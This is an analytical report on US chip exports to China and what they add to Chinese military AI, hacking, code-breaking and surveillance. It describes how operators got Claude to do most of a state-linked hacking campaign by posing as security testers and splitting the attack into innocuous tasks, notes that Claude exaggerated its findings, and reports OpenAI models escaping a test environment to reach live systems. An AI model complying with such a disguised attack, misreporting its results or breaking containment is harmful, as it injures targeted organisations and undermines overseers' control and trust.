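The DeepSeek case is better documented than the Alibaba allegations, and it doesn't depend on a secret arrangement between the company and the army. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until the controls of October 2023. Nvidia's engineers gave the company technical help during 2024. Moolenaar described this help in a letter to the commerce secretary on 28 January 2026, based on documents Nvidia had given the House Select Committee on China (2026).

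The letter accepts that Nvidia had no public reason to suspect DeepSeek at the time. DeepSeek was not on any US blacklist, and no public record identified it as a military contractor, so Nvidia supported it as it would an ordinary commercial partner. DeepSeek released V3 for anyone to download in December 2024. The following month it did the same with R1, a model built on V3 that reasons through problems at length.

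Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve a civilian product, and within months the PLA was using it. By March 2025 there were reports of DeepSeek models in military hospitals and in units that plan for wartime mobilisation. Later that year the PLA requested the DeepSeek-based command and analysis systems described earlier, and police forces were also adopting the models.

It is less clear how much Nvidia's help mattered. The letter says that Nvidia staff helped DeepSeek save heavily on training through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and cites internal reports that V3 needed only 2.788 million chip-hours. Both the phrase and the figure also appear, almost word for word, in the technical report DeepSeek published in December 2024, where they describe DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia's employees may have been summarising that report. They may also have made a real contribution,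 but these quotations don't show how large it was.

The committee is a party to the dispute. Moolenaar had already called for US stock exchanges to remove Alibaba, and the letter asks the government to restrict the use of Chinese AI models in the United States. It says the army's adoption of DeepSeek made the company's "true nature" clear. But PLA researchers have also adapted Meta's Llama, and that doesn't make Meta a Chinese military company. According to Reuters, US officials believe that DeepSeek is aiding the military, which would be a closer tie than publishing a model, but the army's use of a free download can't establish that by itself.

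Nvidia replied that it made no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, just as it would be "nonsensical" for the American military to use Chinese technology. Even if this is true of chips, it doesn't address Moolenaar's complaint about a model that American chips and advice had improved. A Chinese Embassy spokesman objected to "moves to overstretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and tech issues". The Standard reported that DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment.

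### What can a seller know?

Moolenaar concludes from the case that sales to apparently non-military users in China will "inevitably" break the ban on military use. The January rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security presented as permitting sales "under controlled conditions", is based on the assumption that such sales can comply with the ban.

When Nvidia sells H200s, it can check the buyer's registered owners, search the US lists and look for the buyer's name in published military contracts. It can also ask how the buyer screens its customers and secures the building. DeepSeek would probably have passed all these checks in 2024. At the time of sale, Nvidia cannot know who will rent the chips next year or which contracts the army will award after delivery.

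BIS requires a list of remote users. This is practical for a buyer that plans to lease the chips to six large companies for a year, but much less so for a public cloud, where new customers open accounts every day and some are contractors whose military work nobody has published.

The seller therefore relies on the buyer, who has duties to both governments. If an intelligence agency asked Alibaba for time on its H200s, the American licence would require Alibaba to refuse, while Article 7 would require it to help and to keep the request secret. Customer screening is weakest in the case that would most worry Washington, because the buyer could not legally tell Nvidia what had happened.

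Evidence also suggests that some Chinese operators don't screen their customers as the rule expects. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University rented servers with H200s, about 25 years after Washington blacklisted it. Those chips can't have come through the new licences, because the first licensed deliveries reached China in August, so the operator had made no promise to BIS. A licensed buyer would have more reason to screen its customers, since it could be penalised for breaking its promise.

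A buyer's promise not to serve the military has some value. A military customer that rented thousands of chips for months would be hard to miss in the buyer's own billing records. If the Americans found out, the buyer could lose its future supply, so a company waiting for another 50,000 chips has a strong reason to turn such a customer away. The threat works only while the buyer expects more deliveries, and by mid-November Nvidia's forecast included no further H200 sales to China.

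### Can any promise cover a model that anyone can download?

A buyer can restrict access to its data centre, but it can't control a model after publishing it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January rule tries to cover models as well as chips. It restricts passing trained parameters to undisclosed users, and it also prohibits barred parties from remotely accessing "any algorithm trained on" the licensed chips. If Alibaba trained a Qwen model on H200s, it would have to stop the PLA from using that model over the internet, even if the model ran on Huawei chips.

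Both conditions apply only when the buyer or another user of the chips rents out computing power (infrastructure as a service). In its explanation of the rule, BIS includes training and running AI models for customers in this category, so a company that sells access to its own model might be covered. A laboratory that used the chips only for its own research and then gave the model away might not be. It would still have to confirm that the chips were not for a military use, but it could honestly do so if it was training a general-purpose model and had no military customer.

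If BIS closed this gap by telling every buyer that publishing a model trained on H200s would break the licence, the rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on secret military rentals, because publication is visible. Inspectors would still have to prove which chips the developer had used, and a model's parameters don't reliably identify the hardware that trained it. A large Chinese company may own H800s from 2023, rent Blackwells in Malaysia and have Huawei chips at home. Inspectors would need its internal records to establish which of these it had used to train a particular model.

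Distillation would make the origin even harder to trace. A company could train a strong model on licensed H200s, have it answer millions of questions, and use the answers to train a second model on Huawei chips. The second model would gain much of the first one's ability, but the company could truthfully say that the second model had never been trained on an American chip. To cover this, the rule would have to extend to all of the first model's output.

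A ban on publishing models would also deprive civilian users worldwide of free models, but it would not keep the army from getting them. DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, so they would fit on a portable drive that costs less than a hundred dollars. An employee could hand that drive to an officer without leaving a trace on the internet, and the army could then run the model on its own machines.

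An end-user promise can therefore restrict who uses the chips directly, and perhaps who queries a model over a network, but it cannot keep a finished model from the army of the country where the company trained it. To limit the models that the PLA can get this way, the United States would have to limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, including those with no military ties. Moolenaar accepts this and wants strict enforcement of the H200 conditions even if it "effectively prevents" the exports.

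## What does it add to hacking, spying and code-breaking?

Hacking depends more directly on computing power than most military work does, because an AI model can do nearly all of it. To break into foreign networks, a state needs little more than a capable model, chips to run it and people to choose targets. It can also use its chips to read what it has stolen or to look for weaknesses in encryption.

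### Many attempts at once

Hackers spend most of their time finding out which machines a network has, what software those machines run, and whether that software has a flaw. AI agents can do this too, and work on one target hardly depends on work on another, so a thousand agents can do about a thousand times as much as one. This work is all inference, so twice as many chips can run twice as many agents.

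Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tested public models on a simulated attack on a company network. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, though no model finished the attack. A full attempt cost about £65, which buys about 40 hours on one chip at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. At that rate, 1,000 chips could make nearly 600 attempts a day, and the 80,000 or so that Nvidia seems to have sold to China in the autumn could make more than 45,000.

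Repeated attempts can also partly make up for a weaker model. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It succeeded in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest American models succeeded in six or seven. If K3's true success rate is 10% and its attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), about the same as one attempt by the strongest American models.

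This doesn't work for tasks the weaker model cannot do at all. On 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had switched off those models' safeguards. Each failed attempt also gives the victim another chance to notice, and the NCSC found that attacks by current models were noisy and fairly easy to detect.

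Moonshot AI planned to publish K3's 2.8 trillion parameters within days of the test. At 8 bits each, they fill the memory of about 20 H200s. The model is too large for a hobbyist to run at home, but a small company could rent three servers to run it.

### The campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case of AI hacking by a state. In mid-September 2025, the American AI company noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. It believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

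The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were testing defences. They also divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own. Claude then searched the networks, found flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and tried stolen passwords. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from searching to breaking in and the choice of which data to take.

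Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check what it had found. The need for these checks limits the value of extra chips. If people still do 10–20% of the work, a team of fixed size can do at most five to ten times as much as it could without AI, however many chips it has. The number of chips becomes the limit only when agents need much less supervision.

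The campaign itself needed very few chips. Anthropic recorded several requests per second. If five arrived every second and each took 20 seconds to answer, 100 would be in progress at any moment. Eight H200s can run 100 agents at the rate assumed earlier. Claude may be much larger than the model assumed for that rate, but even ten times as many chips would be only 80.

Outside experts criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. It named no victims, gave no technical traces that other companies could look for in their own networks, and did not explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese state. It also had to correct the figure of thousands of requests per second in its first announcement. Independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski observed that the tools were mostly ordinary open-source software, and that only the coordination and volume were new. Anthropic's estimate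 of how much Claude did is fairly credible because it comes from the company's own logs, but its attribution to China is harder to assess because outsiders have to take it on trust.

### What does an American model imply about chips?

The operators used no exported chips for the AI part of this campaign. Claude ran in data centres serving Anthropic, and the operators reached it through customer accounts. Stricter chip controls would not have stopped them, so the case is poor evidence that selling chips to China enables hacking.

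The case does show that a state would gain secrecy by running a good model on its own chips. Anthropic could see the group's requests, and over the following ten days it banned the accounts and warned victims. If the same group had run a published model in Hangzhou, no American company would have seen its requests, and Chinese law could have obliged the data centre's operator to help and keep quiet.

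Access to American models is also unreliable. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide, which would have suddenly cut off any intelligence agency that depended on them.

An agency that avoids these risks has to use a weaker model. K3's test results suggest that this was still a serious handicap in mid-2026, but a smaller one than in 2025. China already has far more than the 80 chips that a similar campaign would need. More chips would let its agencies run many such campaigns at once, if they also had enough people to supervise them.

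### What happened in 2026?

The most striking AI intrusions of 2026 involved no foreign state. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment the company thought was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Meta reported that its AI had hacked another company. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular claim that OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

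Their paper also concludes that AI does not yet break into networks with sound basic security. That fits the known campaigns, in which attackers exploited unpatched software and default passwords. But the flaw that OpenAI's models found was previously unknown, so Hugging Face could not have patched it. Anthropic has reported that a preview of its most advanced model, working on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser.

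It is much less clear how widely Chinese state hackers now use AI. Anthropic attached 37 group labels to its September 2026 report on misuse, but the labels alone don't show which groups work for a government. In 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI warned that a China-linked group called QTFY was targeting military systems and critical infrastructure, but their notice of the warning does not mention AI.

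### Contractors and a practice network

Chinese agencies also buy hacking from private companies. The best known is i-Soon, a Shanghai company whose internal files appeared online in February 2024. A year later, the US Justice Department charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the department, i-Soon sometimes hacked on orders and sometimes on its own initiative, and sold or tried to sell the stolen data to at least 43 offices of the police and the Ministry of State Security. The company charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

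The charges cover conduct up to 2023, before AI agents could do much of this work. But cheap agents could make a difference to a company like i-Soon. When such a company hacks on speculation, it has to guess which accounts will find a buyer, and it can't afford many wrong guesses if each break-in takes skilled people days. If an attempt cost a hundred dollars or so, the company could go after people whom no agency would have paid it to hack.

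Like the army's small suppliers, a contractor of this kind would download a model and rent chips, so a large supply of chips to rent might help the contractor more than the ministry's own hackers. The contractor may look to the cloud company like any other small technology business that wants 24 chips.

The PLA is interested in similar tools. McFaul and Bresnick found a notice from March 2025 in which a unit in Anhui Province asked for a cyber range, a closed network where people can practise attack and defence. The range had to work with DeepSeek and other large models and include "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" functions. Developers could also use such a range to improve an AI agent by trial and error, because software can check whether each attempt succeeded. That would take many more chips than training soldiers would, perhaps hundreds for several weeks. The notice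 doesn't show which use the unit intended, or whether anyone built the range.

### Reading everything

Spies often steal more than they can read. According to the Washington Post, i-Soon's files listed 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration data and 3 terabytes of call records from a South Korean phone company. If the 95 gigabytes were all plain text, they would contain 24 billion word-pieces, at about four characters each. A person reading eight hours a day would need about 600 years to read that much. Fifty H200s running a 70-billion-parameter model could process it in a day, at the rate worked out earlier.

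Ordinary software could already search tables such as call records, so AI adds the most when the material is letters, reports or recorded conversations. It can translate them, summarise them and detect when two people are discussing the same project under different names. In the Anthropic case, Claude did some of this during the intrusion. At one technology company, it searched databases for proprietary information and sorted what it found by intelligence value.

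When a model can do the reading, it becomes worthwhile to steal data that nobody would have had time to read. Data stolen years ago also becomes more valuable, because an agency can analyse the same archive every year with a better model. As with the army's intelligence reports, reasoning about the data takes far more computing power than reading it. If the model wrote 100 word-pieces of reasoning for each one it read, the 50 chips would need well over three months.

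More chips won't make a model's answers reliable. If it wrongly flags one person in a thousand, a search through ten million travellers yields 10,000 false leads. Investigators have to check these leads, or innocent people come under suspicion.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Much of the data that spies collect is encrypted. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers first agree on a secret key using public-key cryptography, then encrypt everything else with that key. One common method uses elliptic curves. Each computer combines a secret number with a public point on a curve and sends the result. Computing the result is easy, but an eavesdropper has no known fast way to recover the secret number from it.

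On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). But NSA (2026) separately urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods should withstand both ordinary computers and future quantum computers, which could break much of today's public-key cryptography.

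The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Whitehouse saw "no immediate threat" and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. Whitehouse called it a matter for "the domain of national security", but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

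The New York Times then reported that the weakness is in elliptic-curve cryptography. Anthropic had known about it since at least October and OpenAI reproduced it in November, according to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*. Whether an attack is practical depends on the size of the weakness, which is still secret. The best published attack on a common 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A million chips, each doing 10 billion steps a second, would need about a million billion years. If the weakness made the work 67 million times easier, they would still need 16 million years. So even though the weakness is real, experts may still be right that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, as they told Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*.

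The problem is urgent because encrypted data can be stored now and decrypted later, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting it for this purpose. Someone who has recorded both the key exchange and the messages can wait for a better attack, recover the key and read the messages. Upgrading the system afterwards does not protect those recordings. The NCSC wants the highest-priority systems to change over by the end of 2030. A file sent just before then that must stay secret for ten years is safe only if nobody can break the old method before the end of 2040.

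Digital signatures, which prove that a message or program is genuine, carry a different risk. A forged signature works only while other computers still accept the old method. But some devices have the signature check built into their hardware, so owners may have to replace the devices.

The four papers that Anthropic published on 30 November are a separate matter. They concern lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One describes a quantum attack, but it would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). The other three support the security of lattice methods. The US standards remain unbroken, and the NCSC advised organisations to keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

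### Would more chips bring such discoveries sooner?

An earlier discovery shows roughly how much computing a search can take. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method that experts had examined for two years. The weakness cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that the model worked largely on its own for about 60 hours and that the computing cost around $100,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that pays for about 830 chips for 60 hours.

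China has many times that number, so it has enough chips for a single search of this size, but it may lack a good enough model. Extra chips would help it train one, which is probably the main way exports could lead to such discoveries sooner.

More chips could also allow a rival state to run more searches for ways to break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they had not cracked encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. If so, the number of chips now limits code-breaking research. The article also reports that the government asked the companies to pause this work. The NSA denies that it is slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

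Chinese models can already do some of this research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a public test of 119 proposals for new Chinese encryption standards. Chinese models helped find 63 of the 556 reported problems, and 25 of the 63 were critical. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, made the model credited in 56 of the 63. The proposals were experimental designs, and some of the flaws were in their software. Weaknesses in a method that mathematicians have studied for 40 years are much harder to find.

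Even so, the Americans' lead may not last long. OpenAI reproduced Anthropic's result within a month or two, and rivals now know that such a result is possible and roughly where to look for it. They might also steal the method, a risk that VandeHei says worries intelligence officials. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they intended.

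Exploiting a weakness may also take many chips. Suppose an improved attack needed 2⁷⁸ steps. At 10 billion steps per chip per second, a million chips would recover one key in about a year, and 100,000 chips would take ten. In that range, a large delivery of chips could determine which messages a state could read. No realistic number of chips would be enough for an attack that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps, while a single server could carry out one that needed 2⁵⁰.

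### What do defenders gain?

Defenders can use the same models and chips to find flaws before attackers do. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness and withdrew their proposal before it became a standard. The Chinese test likewise exposes bad designs before China adopts them. Anthropic also used Claude to analyse the records of the 2025 campaign.

The United States still has more computing power than China, with 75% of the world's total against China's 14%. If American defenders and Chinese attackers searched the same programs with equally good models and devoted the same share of their chips to it, each side's chance of finding a given flaw first would be roughly proportional to its computing power. The attackers would then find about 16 of every 100 flaws first. Sending a million H200s to China would raise that to about 20.

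Attackers can devote a larger share of their chips to the search, however, and even when defenders find a flaw first, someone has to write and test the repair and every user has to install it. AI speeds up the writing and testing, but a hospital may wait months before it can restart its machines. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If they are right, more computing power on both sides would help attackers most against organisations that update slowly.

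Chips in China would also help Chinese defenders, and a fix to shared software protects everyone who installs it. But since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days, which can be before a fix exists. An intelligence agency could learn of a flaw from the ministry while foreign users were still exposed to it.

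## What happens to people living under the rival government?

Phone companies, banks, railways and hotels already pass their records to the Chinese government, so it does not need to hack its own population. It has far more information than its police can look at, so they rely increasingly on software to decide whom to watch. Much of that software runs on old or cheap hardware, and the part that needs large numbers of advanced chips is fairly new.

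### From a camera to a case file

Surveillance cameras record far more footage than people can watch. *Tyranny of City Brain*, a study of urban surveillance in China, argues that millions of cameras are of little use without a way to monitor the footage in real time. Face recognition software does part of this monitoring. It finds a face in the picture, turns it into a list of a few hundred numbers, and compares that list with the lists for people the police are looking for.

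*The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate of 600 million cameras in Skynet, one of China's surveillance networks. If the software needed 20 billion calculations to convert each face for comparison, an H200 running at 40% of its top speed could convert about 3.4 billion faces a day. If each camera sent in 1,000 faces a day, about 175 chips could convert them all. Comparing every face with a watch list of a million people would add about 5% to the work. Comparing every face with all 1.4 billion residents would take more than 12,000 chips, though a good index would avoid most of those comparisons.

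These figures leave out finding faces in the video, which small chips inside newer cameras can do. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) describes a complete face-recognition system at a vocational school in Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates conflict and security, and found the $113,000 contract for the system in government records. Fifteen terminals from the Chinese camera maker Hikvision recognise students at the canteen and at building entrances. Each terminal stores 50,000 faces, identifies a person in under 0.2 seconds and alerts staff when a student breaks the curfew. Ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards do the heavier processing. All of these chips fall below the American export thresholds.

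The police then connect a face to their other records. CSET's *How China harnesses data fusion to make sense of surveillance data* describes how the Sharp Eyes programme collects phone numbers, WeChat accounts and device identifiers. The authorities combine these with location data and send them to "integration platforms" in Xinjiang and at least four other provinces. Getting departments to share data in compatible formats is hard, but the computing is mostly ordinary database work.

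Scoring people takes even less computing power. If officials applied 50 deductions to each of China's 12 million Uyghurs, that would be 600 million subtractions, which a phone can do in about a second.

Language models are the newest part of the system. They can summarise a suspect's messages, search records in answer to a plainly worded question, and draft a report. The larger models run on data-centre chips because they need much more memory than a typical gaming card has.

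| Step | Typical hardware | Are many advanced chips necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising faces and number plates | Chips in cameras, gaming cards, older data-centre chips | Rarely |
| Joining databases and scoring people | Ordinary servers | No |
| Drafting and summarising case files | A few data-centre chips, American or Chinese | No |
| Describing what people do on video | Data-centre chips | Yes, for a large camera network |
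| Reading a whole population's messages | Data-centre chips | Yes, thousands or more |

### What did American companies supply earlier?

The fullest record of foreign technology in Chinese policing covers an earlier wave of exports. In September 2025, the Associated Press published an investigation into American companies' sales over the previous 25 years. Kang (2025), in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, writes that these companies "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance system.

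The evidence includes over 4,000 procurement bids and more than 20,000 leaked emails from Landasoft, a Chinese surveillance company, according to the Associated Press' *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role*. A whistleblower took thousands of pages of classified government blueprints out of China, and reporters interviewed more than 100 engineers, executives, officials and police officers. Such documents are good evidence of what companies sold, but they seldom show how much a particular product contributed to a particular arrest.

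Many of the documents concern the Golden Shield, a project to digitise the police. The government began planning it soon after the Tiananmen protests of 1989. *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System* (Haver, 2022) reports that the first phase set up eight national databases, including one that helps officers look up anyone in the country. In 2009 IBM worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on a second phase meant to predict crime and protest. Huadi's blueprint included the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule".

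Landasoft sold IBM's police-analysis software, i2, and then copied it, according to leaked emails. Its own version powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the system that Xinjiang's police used to choose people for questioning and detention. The software tagged people with labels such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Administrators often scored people out of 100 and deducted points for growing a beard, being aged 15 to 55, or being Uyghur.

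In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and police detained most of them. It flagged Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan, and police sent her to a camp. In all, the authorities put around a million people into camps and prisons. The technology was unreliable. Cameras often misidentified people, and Landasoft's engineers once rushed to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people the software had classed as high-risk. But a former government engineer said officers heard that "computers cannot lie" and often followed the platform's orders without question.

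AI chips were only a small part of these sales. The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* reports that Nvidia and Intel worked with China's three biggest surveillance companies to add AI to camera systems, including some in Xinjiang and Tibet, until the US imposed sanctions. *Takeaways from AP's investigation* reports that both ended their partnerships with the top two in 2019. But in 2022 Nvidia wrote on social media that two other surveillance companies, Watrix and GEOAI, had used its chips to train patrol drones and software that recognises people by their walk. Until 2024, Intel had technical dealings with Hisign, a fingerprint company that had sold to Xinjiang's police.

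Nvidia's chips remained in surveillance products after a partnership ended. The China Project published *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* in 2023, four years after Hikvision was sanctioned. IPVM reported in *China Uyghur Analytic Projects Require Intel And NVIDIA, Intel Condemns, NVIDIA Silent* that at least eight Chinese police projects required Nvidia and Intel chips for software that detects Uyghurs.

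Nvidia told the AP that it makes no surveillance systems, does not work with police in China and did not design the H20 for police surveillance. It said it no longer works with Watrix or GEOAI, but did not address its past work with police. Intel promised to "act swiftly" on any credible report of misuse. IBM called its dealings with Chinese agencies "old, stale interactions" and said it had barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015. Xinjiang's government said that it uses the technology against terrorism and crime, respects privacy and targets no ethnic group, but this last claim is hard to reconcile with a scoring system that deducts points for being Uyghur.

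### How far does the parallel with AI chips hold?

Sellers have often dealt with companies that serve both ordinary customers and the police. *How China's Intrusive Surveillance Runs On US AI Technology* (Low, 2020) reproduces a New York Times investigation of a computing centre in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, that analyses police video. Intel and Nvidia had sold the centre's chips to Sugon, a Chinese company that supplies the army and police but also makes computers for ordinary businesses. Both chipmakers said they had not known of any misuse, although Nvidia had praised the centre's "high capacity video surveillance application" in its marketing material.

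Exported equipment can also stay in use after export policy changes. Kang found 2025 maintenance contracts for IBM, Dell and Cisco equipment in the police systems that track the Yangs, a farming family who have protested for 16 years against the seizure of their land. Police have repeatedly stopped them from taking their complaint to Beijing.

The comparison is weaker on expertise. The earlier exporters sold designs, software and advice to a country whose own capability was "close to zero", as Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations told the AP. H200s don't provide policing expertise, and Chinese companies such as Hikvision now sell surveillance systems to the rest of the world. A ban in 2009 might have delayed the whole project by years, but a ban on H200s would be a much smaller obstacle because the police and their suppliers would use more Huawei chips or older Nvidia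 ones.

### AI from arrest to prison

Ryan and colleagues used procurement documents, police announcements and state media to trace how AI has spread through China's criminal justice system. A "City Brain" in Shanghai's Pudong district drew on at least 290,000 cameras by 2021. One town in the district hired Baidu to add software that reports illegal parking and sounds an alarm when a crowd gathers. Hangzhou added DeepSeek's R1 to a similar system in February 2025.

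Shanghai's prosecutors use the 206 System, built by iFlytek, to help decide whether to arrest a suspect or grant bail. It weighs more than 50 factors, including the suspect's job, assets and credit history. Defendants learn what it recommended but cannot examine its data or error rate. The prosecutors have also trained language models on more than 200,000 legal documents. If a model recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and complete an approval form. That makes it more work to be lenient, in a country whose courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

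Some prisons also try to read emotions. In Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flagged prisoners who seemed angry, and a psychologist then intervened. Fujian's prison authority says it uses DeepSeek to build profiles of prisoners from their communications, family background and risk reports.

Such uses can change a person's life but need very little computing power. If Shanghai's legal documents average 5,000 word-pieces each, eight H200s could train a 70-billion-parameter model on them in about a day and a half. If prosecutors nationwide handled two million cases in a year, with 100,000 word-pieces per file, one H200 could process that year's files in about 13 months.

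Officials and suppliers gain from making these systems sound advanced. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and did not check most of the claims in detail, so some of the capabilities may be just marketing. They also doubt that AI poses a new kind of threat to Chinese justice, and describe the difference as one of degree.

Police use of DeepSeek looked modest in 2025. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, found projects in which the model analyses video, combines case data and advises officers at the scene. Most were still pilots, and officers mainly used DeepSeek to draft documents. Citing a 2024 book, the paper also says that local police remain extremely dependent on manpower. The book supports this but predates the DeepSeek models that police adopted, so it isn't evidence of how officers use them.

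An earlier article, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek*, reports that police in Nanchang asked DeepSeek's model for the relevant law while settling a family's housing dispute, and that Chengdu's police connected it to their data centres. According to the article, some local governments may have adopted DeepSeek mostly to attract attention. China's internet regulator has advised public-safety bodies not to rely exclusively on AI for decisions.

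### How does censorship use AI?

A developer can build censorship into a model so that it avoids forbidden subjects by itself. To measure this, Ryan and colleagues collected 200 images. About 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen protests and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and the rest were harmless pictures for comparison. They asked Chinese and American models to describe each picture and explain its significance in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and repeated every test twice. They compared how often the models answered, which important words they left out, which language they replied in, and how much their answers differed in meaning.

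Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship. When shown a picture of a protest over Xinjiang and prompted in Chinese, it described a rally "with politically biased content" and repeated government talking points. When prompted in English, it mentioned international concern about surveillance and restrictions on religion. Chinese models refused most often on servers of Singapore-based providers, but some also refused on American ones, so at least part of the censorship is in the models themselves.

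The other results were less clear. DeepSeek's model was small and may not have recognised some scenes. OpenAI's ChatGPT would not name China's former president Hu Jintao, probably because of its privacy rules, so a missing name is weak evidence of political censorship.

Developers train censorship into a model beforehand, so it takes almost no extra computing power when the model runs. China's national standard requires a model to refuse at least 95% of test questions on forbidden subjects. A developer can meet that target with either Huawei chips or H200s.

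Checking what users post takes more computing power. Chinese law requires platforms to police their users, which has created a market for censorship tools. Tencent and Baidu sell theirs to smaller companies, and Baidu's can screen text, pictures and live video on a customer's own servers. Human reviewers still judge satire, coded language and newly sensitive political topics. In 100 job advertisements from 2025, this work usually paid 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, or about $420 to $840.

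At $2 an hour, an H200 costs about $1,460 a month, as much as two or three of these reviewers. At the rates used earlier, a model running on it could read as much text as about 4,500 people. Even if the model wrote 100 word-pieces of reasoning for every one it read, a single chip would do the work of more than 40 reviewers. Companies therefore already have a strong reason to automate the work, and would still have one if chips cost several times as much. They keep people mainly because models still misjudge difficult cases.

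### Monitoring minority languages

Most Chinese commercial models are poor at Uyghur and Tibetan because too few people speak these languages to make better models profitable. The state is funding better ones. In 2023 the education ministry set up a national laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. According to Ryan and colleagues, the laboratory plans a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would follow online discussions, measure the sentiment expressed in them and give early warning of trouble. The laboratory also aims to monitor speakers of these languages in neighbouring countries.

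The same university bought a facial-recognition server for "smart classrooms", according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). C4ADS counted at least 56 restricted American chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes over six and a half months, but the fact sheet doesn't specify which chip was in this server.

Teaching a model another language takes few chips. The South-East Asian models mentioned earlier needed fewer than 200. The Minzu laboratory probably has more trouble finding enough Uyghur and Tibetan text than getting enough chips.

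Running the model also takes few chips. At the rates assumed earlier, about 25 H200s could process all the messages that 12 million Uyghurs send. The number might be two or three times higher, because models often split words in less common languages into more pieces. Huawei's chips can also run it. In September 2025, China Mobile's Tibet branch was looking for a contractor to move a Tibetan model onto them. Export limits can therefore do very little to protect the minorities that Chinese surveillance has harmed most.

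### Would repression be weaker without imported chips?

The mass detentions in Xinjiang depended mainly on people and databases. The authorities recruited nearly 100,000 officers, connected over 7,000 police outposts and collected fingerprints and face scans door to door. Six former officers and administrators told the AP that officials had set arrest quotas. Under quotas, software affects whom the police detain more than how many, so cruder software might have sent a similar number of people to the camps.

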